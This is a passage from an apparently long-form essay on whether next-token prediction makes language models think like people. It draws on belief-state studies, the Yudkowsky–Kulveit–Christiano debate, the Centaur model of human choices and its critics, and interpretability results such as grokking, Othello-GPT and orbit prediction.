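A language model trained on the internet has probably never seen the output of most such machines. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from each of 40 machines, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models had to infer each machine's behaviour from the prompt alone. Late in the prompt, a regression on a model's internal activity recovered the correct belief states, with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers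 replaced the model's belief state with a different one, its predictions moved towards what the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect.

This is better evidence than the small networks provide, because nobody had trained these models on the machines. But the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model the researchers discuss most, were typically about as accurate as the best predictions possible from the last three to five symbols. The researchers showed that the model's internal activity held more information than the previous symbol alone. They didn't test whether it held more than the last four or five symbols, which are often enough to give nearly the right belief state.

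Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, concluded that models do rely on windows of recent symbols. They compared 12 models with several known prediction methods on 75 machines, and no single method matched the models throughout. They then looked inside Qwen3-1.7B. The most revealing machines were those whose hidden state changes slowly and whose symbols give only weak hints about it, since predicting them well requires combining evidence from a long stretch. The belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, could be read from the model's first few layers, but replacing the activity changed the output only in later layers. Of the practical methods they tested inside the model, a weighted window of recent symbols had the strongest effect on its predictions. They think models use such windows even where looking further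 back would lower the loss. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could read the belief state but could not change the predictions through it.

Both studies find that belief states can be read from these models, but they differ on how much the models depend on them. The question would be easier to settle with sequences where a short window and full tracking give very different answers.

Ordinary text is harder to study, since nobody can list its hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes, as belief states would. He found 13 candidates. In five, a token's position within the shape predicted what came next better than any single feature did. None of the three random groups he used for comparison showed this. Only one of the five also let him steer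 the model's writing fairly well by changing the position. That group seems to track grammatical person, such as whether a text is about "I" or "they", which is much simpler than following an argument. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### The same output from different mechanisms

A second machine could flip its coin at the start of each cycle, store the result, print 0 and 1, and then print the stored result. Its output would have the same probabilities as the original machine's, but it would contain an extra hidden fact, the stored coin flip. Nobody could tell from the output which machine produced it, however much they read, and knowing which one did would not improve a perfect predictor's predictions. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that infinitely many machines can produce any given distribution of text.

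Accurate prediction also doesn't determine which method the predictor uses. You could predict the coin machine perfectly by finding your place and then counting to three over and over. You could also use a table of the last three symbols, which needs only six entries because 000 and 111 never occur. Both methods would have the same loss on any amount of the machine's normal output.

The two methods would differ if the machine developed a fault. If it misprinted one symbol, someone counting would carry on correctly, while the table would have a wrong entry or none until the misprint was more than three symbols back. If the machine skipped a symbol, the table would be right again after three more symbols, but someone only counting would be out of step from then on. Neither method is better in every unfamiliar situation, and training on normal output gives no reason to prefer one to the other.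 *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) likewise notes that the theory of perfect prediction doesn't tell you how a network will handle sequences it never saw in training, and looks to the network's design for that.

A network can track belief states in more than one way. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that perfectly predicts the machine with two coin flips, although a linear regression can't read the belief states from it. Accurate prediction determines which pasts a predictor has to treat differently, but not how it does so.

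### Limited size, data and computing power

All of this concerns perfect prediction, which real models don't achieve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a formula in which the avoidable part of the loss depends mainly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data. Increasing only the other one barely reduces the loss. For example, more text barely helps a network that is too small to represent the patterns in it.

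An approximation can also be so close to perfect that training hardly rewards anything better. One example is the machine that prints two coin flips and then whether they differ. A run of 0s fits its rule at any point in the cycle, because two 0s match and the machine then prints another 0. If you see only a window of recent symbols and they are all 0s, you can't tell where you are in the cycle, but someone who had kept track from the start could. So no window is long enough to guarantee perfect prediction. But fewer than one in a million stretches of 30 symbols are all 0s, and other ambiguous sequences also become rarer as the window grows. The longer the window, the less a model gains by keeping track from the start.

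Dai and colleagues trained a small transformer on symbols from a single machine with three hidden states. The transformer learned to attend mostly to a few recent symbols. Its weights were almost the same as those of the best predictor in one simple class of predictors that use the last eight symbols.

Some kinds of structure are impossible for any practical predictor to learn. Suppose the coin machine used a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short secret number into a long series that looks like coin flips. With unlimited computing power, you could try every secret number until one fitted, and then predict every symbol. Anyone else's loss would stay at 1/3 of a bit per symbol. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information that counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. By that standard, the lowest loss a model can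 reach depends on the model as well as on the text. A line of reasoning may determine exactly what an author writes next and still be as unpredictable as chance for a network that can't carry out the steps in the time it has.

### Rare failures in a low average

A low average loss limits how often a model can be badly wrong. Divergence is never negative, so very good predictions can't cancel out very bad ones. If a model's average divergence is 0.001 bits per token, it can be wrong by 10 bits or more on at most one token in 10,000. Being wrong by 10 bits means, for example, giving a probability of about 0.1% to a token that was certain to come next.

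A model's average error rate doesn't show where its errors are. A model that mispredicts one token in 10,000 makes about one error every 25 pages. A reader would never notice this in a novel or a news archive, but in a 25-page proof, the mispredicted token could be the one that states the key idea. A model could therefore predict mathematical writing almost perfectly and still be unable to find such proofs.

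Looking at single words doesn't fully solve this. If a model gives the actual next word a low probability, it may have missed something a person would have worked out, or the writer may have had many words to choose from. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* points out that telling these cases apart requires asking people. Tests with definite answers are better for finding what a model has missed, because the right answer doesn't depend on the writer's taste.

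### When a table is enough

The mathematics supports the argument from text by showing that a perfect predictor must distinguish any two preceding texts that lead to different continuations, even when the difference lies in something the text never mentions, such as the writer's plan. The experiments show that ordinary next-token training can teach a model to make many of these distinctions. Neither the mathematics nor the experiments show that the predictor has to work the way the writer did.

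Yudkowsky's claim was about GPT-3, a finite network whose predictions were far from perfect, so a theorem about perfect prediction can't refute it. A network that relied on short windows of text and lookup tables could have a low loss and still be shallow in his sense.

The larger the table a task would require, the further training pushes a network beyond memorizing one. For the coin machine, six entries are enough, and counting would not improve the network's predictions. A table of long sums would be too big to store, so a network that gets most of them right must have learned something closer to the carrying rule. Human writing contains both kinds of regularity, which would explain why a model can rely on shallow patterns in one task but not in another.

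## Whether a good predictor must think as people do

A model could predict people extremely well using methods that no person uses. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that we should expect this. He was replying to people who think a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky argued that a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer, because the writer may have had the easier job. One of his examples is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A line might read "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A model that reads the line from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. For a number this small, it could try primes one after another, but with large primes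 that takes far too long, and Yudkowsky didn't expect any GPT to manage it.

The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the list gave the primes first, predicting the product would take only multiplication. Writers often work things out in one order and present them in another that is harder to predict. A scientist describes an experiment before giving its result. She learned the result by observation, but a model has to predict it from the description. A rapper can spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

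Yudkowsky also distinguished making a mistake from predicting one. Suppose a pupil repeatedly adds 478 and 256, and one time in five he forgets to carry and writes 624 instead of 734. A good predictor gives 734 a probability of 80% and 624 a probability of 20%, which requires working out both answers and how often the pupil slips. A model could instead copy the pupil by slipping at random one time in five and putting nearly all the probability on its own result, but it would then match his answer only 68% of the time. In the other cases it would give his actual answer almost no probability, which next-token training penalises heavily.

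Yudkowsky concluded that predicting internet text is harder than being a human. He therefore thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a more vivid version of the argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in one bar. She may become very good at acting drunk without getting drunk. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober, because if she were drunk she might mix up one customer with another. Likewise, a model that predicts people's accounts of drug trips would do worse if its own processing became confused.

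People often predict each other by sharing a state of mind. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, you might let yourself feel a little angry. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because you and Alice have the same kind of brain. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they don't expect it to predict people this way. They add that reasoning about an uncertain event rarely looks like a run-through of the event, because it has to keep several possibilities open, as with the pupil's sums.

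The example of the actress gives us a reason to doubt that models share people's impairments, since being drunk makes people worse at thinking and therefore at predicting, but it gives us much less reason to doubt that models share people's methods. If the actress had to predict how the customers would add up their bills, she would do well to learn addition, and she would then really be adding. Even to predict the wrong answer 624, she would have to add the columns without carrying, as the pupil did. She could also already think when she walked into the bar, whereas a network has only what training gives it.

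Yudkowsky's 2023 argument differs from his 2021 claim that GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns. The later argument is about what training rewards, however far a particular network gets, and he said he wasn't claiming that GPTs had reached the level of his more extreme examples. A model that did reach that level would have general procedures, perhaps very powerful ones, but they might not be the ones people use. Evidence that a model generalises well therefore counts against his 2021 claim but doesn't affect the 2023 argument.

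### Whether a harder task makes a different mind

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that models trained on human text needn't stop at human intelligence, but thought Yudkowsky's reasoning about how they would think was confused. He argued that human brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required predicting the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. People predict their sensory input imperfectly, just as GPTs predict internet text imperfectly.

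Kulveit called Yudkowsky's comparison a type error because it compared a task with a level of skill. A system can do well or badly at "predict the next word on the internet", while "being an actual human" suggests the level that humans reach. Christiano made a similar point in the same discussion, where he thought that matching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than matching human performance on the human task.

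Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a program trained on the game wins a third of the time, as random play would, you can't infer anything interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play. Likewise, the lists of primes show that a model always has more to learn, but ignoring them makes its predictions only slightly worse.

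Kulveit thought that whether models think like people depends on what models and people each have to predict, how each is built, and how much computation each can use. Limited computation could make a model's thinking either less or more like a person's. The model might find a method that needs little computation and that no person uses. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and the simplest way to predict those mistakes is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

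Defenders of the essay replied that Kulveit had missed its purpose. One commenter, BabyBeluga, reported talking with skilled Google engineers who believed that networks must level off at human intelligence because people wrote the internet. The engineers changed their minds when BabyBeluga described a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a string that is easy to compute from a text but extremely hard to turn back into that text, so predicting the page is much harder than writing it. Yudkowsky also said that he had been answering people like these engineers. He restated his claim by saying that being a human isn't enough to do GPT's task.

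The restated claim is true but weaker. One later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the restatement a retreat, and added that a conclusion that models think differently from people should depend on whether their tasks differ, not on which task is harder. That seems right, since long division is harder than addition, yet people do both with much the same mental processes. Yudkowsky's examples show that predicting text can take more than human ability, but they don't show how a model that is still far from perfect makes its predictions.

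Commenters also disagreed about whether a model trained only on human data could surpass people. One called titotal imagined a model that had read every human chess game and no computer games. To predict the champion Magnus Carlsen, it would need to understand chess extremely well, but it would learn to play as humans do and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built only to win. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records named the winner first, you could write "white wins" at the top and a good enough predictor would have to supply winning moves. But titotal still considered this pattern-matching on human games. The heading should at least get the model to play like stronger players. Whether it could do more would depend on question (a), how well the model had learned why moves win.

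### Copying the steps that people write down

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs probably think in ways very unlike humans. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would say, or through the predicted words themselves. To forecast how a news story will turn out, for example, a model could predict the ending directly, or it could predict the words of someone who thinks the story through step by step. If the second method gives a better forecast, the model has benefited from copying steps that people take, and those steps lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there.

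Christiano thought each method would be better in some ways. Predicting the ending directly uses a great deal of unspoken knowledge about news stories that no person has. But he expected that having models imitate human steps would work best for most economically useful work. A perfect predictor would hardly need such steps, but he expected AI to transform the world long before anyone built one.

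This distinction allows both sides to be partly right. A model could choose each word by a process unlike anything in a brain, yet write steps that a person would recognise and could check. That fits how chain of thought helps with arithmetic. It fits later systems less well, because post-training on automatically checked problems also rewards steps that no person would have taken, if they lead to right answers.

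### Centaur

If models think as people do, they should at least behave as people do in psychology experiments on thinking. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of text transcripts from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript gave the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed.

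They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They left its original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. They compared the resulting model, Centaur, with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. The table gives the average loss on people's choices (lower is better).

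| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice of three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 on this scale corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, and a loss of 0.58 to about 56%. In the game with a new story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the training data. Psych-101 contained no experiments on logical reasoning, so Centaur's gain on that task suggests that it had learned something about how people answer questions in general.

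Llama's own results are better evidence of what pretraining teaches, because it had not yet trained on any of these transcripts. On average, it predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised models did. It was given each participant's earlier choices, and its pretraining text must have included much writing about psychology experiments. Still, few people would have expected a model trained to predict web pages to come so close to the psychologists' own models.

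### Predicting choices and making them

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, asked how it behaves when it has to make the choices itself. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, picks the left one 55 times in a row, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one from then on. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" would be right on 98 of the 99 plays after the first, and wrong only at the switch. If it played by itself, it would never switch, so it would fail to show the behavior that the experiment was designed to measure.

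Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 plays. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model better than Llama did. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a game in which players choose between two machines and have either one free choice or six. People with six choices more often try the machine they know less about, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people in this game and scored about as well, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8. Despite the similar scores, when Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur picked the better machine as the game went on,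 they found neither the effect of having more choices nor the improvement over time that people show.

Their last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. The player has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules, and lost track of correct ones, much more often than people did.

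Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. One version deleted the instructions, another replaced them with an order to answer J every time, and a third kept only the list of keys the participant had pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two versions and on two of the four in the third, though it did significantly better with the original text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or to alternate.

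The result with the false order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the transcript made it plain that the participant was not pressing J every time, and a good predictor would have ignored the order too. Ignoring it would count against Centaur as an imitator of people who follow instructions, but not as a predictor of what this participant would do next. The version with only the keys matters more, because if a model can beat the psychologists' models without being told what the task was, beating them isn't good evidence that it works through the task as people do.

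Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested whether Centaur has the same limits as people. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be induced to give reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction times may mean little, since a text model has no body to slow it down. The memory test is better because limited memory is part of how people think. A transformer has access to every digit in its input, and training on millions of human choices evidently didn't teach Centaur to imitate the human limit. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's group add that even a model with human limits might explain nothing, since predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it.

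Binz and colleagues had partly answered the last point by using Centaur to find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and got back a possible rule: people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. That rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In these cases, people preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that weighed both the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability fitted as well as Centaur. The researchers had learned something about how people choose,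 but not whether Centaur itself uses such a rule.

Some critics object to the whole approach. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's makers assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. But even a functionalist may want to know whether Centaur gets from question to answer by the same steps as people, not only whether its answers match theirs.

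### Comparing models with brain activity

Brain scans seem to offer a way to compare models with people beyond their behaviour. In their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the game with magic carpets or in an abstract version of it. The scans measure changes in blood flow, which rises and falls with the activity of each brain region. The researchers recorded Centaur's internal activity before each choice and after each result, then used regression to predict each brain region's activity from it.

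Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although its training included no brain data. Both did much better than the variables of a traditional psychological model. A second comparison used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences. Here the training on experiments hardly helped. The benefit was barely statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the layers, and not significant in any single layer. They ran this comparison mainly to check that the training hadn't made the predictions worse.

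Centaur could match the brain scans without thinking as people do. The regression can use any weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that follows the brain's activity. After a player wins, the brain registers the win, and so does any system that has just read about it. Their activity will rise and fall together even if they use the information in different ways. Centaur's training may have improved the match just by teaching it to keep track of wins, losses and earlier choices, which matter to any player of the game.

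Bowers and colleagues make the same objection to comparisons of human vision with networks that recognise objects. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that such correlations can easily arise from factors other than a shared mechanism, so researchers need tests that a network with a different mechanism would probably fail. For the magic carpets, researchers might find situations in which two ways of playing lead to the same choice but require different internal steps, then check whether the model and the brain take the same steps.

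### How post-training affects the match

Most people use post-trained models, so it matters whether post-training makes models more or less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted people's responses. They tested three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, on Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses.

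The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The average effect size, which is the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both are below 0.2, which by convention counts as small. The gap has grown, however, rising from 0.02 in the instruction-following versions of Qwen2 to 0.16 in those of Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

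The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People reason with heuristics and make characteristic mistakes. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model may learn these from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They also considered whether post-trained models match people less well only because their predictions are too confident to reflect the variability in people's answers. If so, a model's single most likely answer should have matched people's as often as it did before post-training, but it didn't.

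Centaur shows that later training needn't have this effect. On experiments outside its training set, it predicted people better than it had before that training, with an effect size of 0.28. The result seems to depend on what the later training rewards.

These findings support part of the argument from text. As base models get better at predicting text in general, they also get better at predicting how people behave in laboratory experiments, including their errors. But "human-like" here means good at predicting humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's actress, who can predict what a drunk person would do while sober herself, would also get an excellent score on Psych-201, so a high score doesn't show that a model thinks as people do.

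The researchers also put facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, before each transcript in the form of an interview. This hardly changed the predictions, with effect sizes from −0.02 to 0.02, even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The result is puzzling if models predict people by working out who they are, especially since Andreas had found that models infer a good deal about a writer from the writing. Perhaps a participant's first few choices already reveal more than age or nationality does, or perhaps the models have learned facts about age groups but can't apply them to one person's key presses.

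### Imitating a particular researcher

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to test thinking more directly. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and sorted each person's papers by topic. They then gave a model a researcher's work on earlier topics and asked it to reason about a problem from that researcher's latest topic. Understanding how the person approaches problems should help with a new topic much more than copying their favourite methods or turns of phrase.

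The main results cover the 100 researchers whose papers human experts had annotated. Three senior doctoral students then graded one attempt for each of them. This is how they graded GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the study:

| Grade | Given work on earlier topics | Given other papers on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| No relation to the researcher's thinking | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of past research | 51% | 26% |
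| A failed attempt to think as the researcher does | 38% | 67% |
| Successful transfer of the way of thinking | 2% | 4% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can simulate a researcher's behaviour but can't yet internalise the thinking behind it. The first claim is less well supported than the second. It rests on the finding that models did better with the researcher's own papers than with somebody else's. But when another model graded how close each attempt came to what the researcher had actually written, all four models in the main comparison did slightly better with no papers than with the researcher's earlier work, so the wrong papers may simply have been a distraction.

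Further training produced a clearer sign of shallow learning. After training on the combined work of many researchers, two small models came closer to the wording of the real papers, but their grades for reasoning from each researcher's usual starting points fell, in one case from 3.51 out of 5 to 2.71.

The test is very demanding, though. Human experts might also struggle to use the introductions to a dozen papers to work out how a colleague would approach an unfamiliar problem, and without their scores it is hard to judge GPT-5.1's 2%. The three graders agreed only moderately. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that published introductions are tidied up, often with help from co-authors and reviewers. And a model could think much as researchers in general do without thinking like one particular researcher.

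### How much language children need

People and models also differ greatly in how much language they need. The BabyLM Challenge, which Demski cited in his debate with Benson-Tilsen, lets entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child has heard by the early teens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 2,000 times as much. Demski said the best entries match GPT-2, but a 13-year-old can do a great deal that GPT-2 couldn't.

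Part of the difference arises because children also see and handle the things people talk about, can ask questions, and start with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years, while a network has only the text. The gap in words therefore exaggerates how much better children are at learning from language alone.

Language models need far more text than children do, which is good evidence that the two learn differently but weaker evidence that they end up thinking differently. One pupil may grasp long multiplication from a single lesson and another only after a thousand worked examples, and both may then use the same method. But a learner who has seen more examples can more often get by on memorised cases, so the amount of text is a reason to suspect that models rely on such cases more than people do.

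The errors a network makes during training would be more informative than its final score. English-speaking children often say "went" at first, switch to "goed" once they learn the past-tense rule, and later return to "went". If a network trained on as much language as a child receives made the same mistakes in the same order, that would suggest it was learning in a similar way, even if it never performed as well as GPT-3.

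## What researchers find inside the models: algorithms or collections of heuristics

A model's predictions don't show how it makes them, so researchers also look inside the model, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Developers can read every number in a network, but it is hard to work out what billions of them do together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

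### Reading, changing and tracing

For each token, every layer of a network revises a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. The simplest way to study this activity is probing, in which researchers record it for many inputs and train a small separate program, the probe, to work out some fact from it, such as the language of a passage. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it. For instance, Dalton could read carries from Olmo 3's activity, but changing them rarely changed the answer in the way the carrying rule predicts.

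Changing the activity is therefore a stronger test. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a model the problem 226 − 68 and replaced part of its activity with that part's activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then becomes more likely to answer 38, that part affects the answer. Researchers can also switch a part off and see which abilities get worse.

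Circuit tracing is a method for trying to follow a model's calculation from input to output. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, describes training a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using units with clearer meanings, called features. One feature might respond to Texas and another to numbers that end in 6. The researchers map which features influence which others, then test the map by changing those features in the original model.

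The imitation is imperfect. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how often the model uses it.

### Adding around a circle

The clearest case of a network learning a general method comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 equals 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

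The network soon memorised the training sums but did badly on sums it had never seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method it had learned:

1. The network turns each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
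2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* using rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. An angle that goes past a full turn starts again from zero, just as the sums do.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it subtracts the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of what is left. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

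With only one value of *k*, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 out of 1, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The researchers also found that the general method had been forming gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums. The sudden improvement came later, as weight decay, a part of training that pushes parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore contain a partly formed procedure that tests of its answers don't reveal.

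Erich Grunewald used this result in *Against LLM Reductionism* (2023) to answer people who called language models lookup tables. The network clearly learned a general procedure (question a), but not one that people use (question b), since people don't add by multiplying cosines. However, it saw nearly a third of all possible sums thousands of times and never had to learn anything else. Grunewald acknowledged much less evidence of such algorithms inside full-sized language models.

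Later work on similar networks shows how easily researchers can miss a method. Networks can also learn to multiply on such a clock, but their calculations had looked like a jumble of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they looked this way because researchers had analyzed them with a mathematical tool suited to addition. On a clock with 7 positions, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, you can add their places in that list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. The networks turn multiplication into addition in the same way. Networks trained with different settings also seem to add by different methods, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these are versions of one abstract algorithm.

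### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It still learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

They used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activity. When they changed the activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Simple probes, which take a weighted sum of the activity, had worked poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Simple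 probes worked well when used to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

These results count against the idea that a predictor can only learn which symbols tend to follow which, because Othello-GPT learned to represent the state of a board that its training text never described. But the results don't show how it works out that state. Later researchers found that it seems to use many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. A rule may use a few moves to predict that a nearby disc has changed colour, and other rules correct the prediction when it is wrong. This reliance on separate rules is partly due to the design, since a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight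 layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether networks trained to predict Othello moves would use the board for other tasks. They gave the networks a little extra training on new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and the networks often gave different answers for identical boards. When they trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In those cases, the network seemed to have recovered just enough of the board to predict the next move.

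A perfect predictor couldn't do this, because two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves later. The finding is still consistent with the probe results, because a probe shows that the information is somewhere in the network, while brief retraining shows what the network readily uses on a new task. By that stricter test, these networks' world model was only partly useful outside the task they learned it for.

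### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also ran the orbit experiment that Krishnan cites. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to much more than planets: the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To see whether the network's method resembled Kepler's or Newton's, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions in each of five samples of solar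 systems.

The researchers got five different formulas, none of them Newton's law of gravitation. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, and three left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

The test was harsh in one respect, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network had little chance of learning the masses from positions. But it could have learned how force falls with distance, and it didn't. Its original task didn't require this, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. A network that fits ellipses would predict these orbits as well as one that calculates forces.

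*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply, supports this explanation. It found that transformers do learn a Newtonian model if researchers build in a few general assumptions, such as that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so their network had to learn from scratch which positions were next to each other. What the network learns also depends on how far back it can look. It learns Kepler's geometry when it can see a long stretch of an orbit, and forces when it can see only a short one. This makes sense, since you can fit an ellipse to a long path, but to predict the next position from only the last few, you need to know how the planet is accelerating.

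The original network could handle new solar systems, so it did have a general procedure. But it lacked the more powerful law that can also be used to answer other questions, and that law is closer to what Yudkowsky means by depth.

### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the carrying rule, or anything like it, in four open language models with no special training in arithmetic. Each number in their problems was a single token, which in Llama 3 8B meant numbers up to 1,000. About 200 neurons in each of that model's later layers were enough for basic arithmetic.

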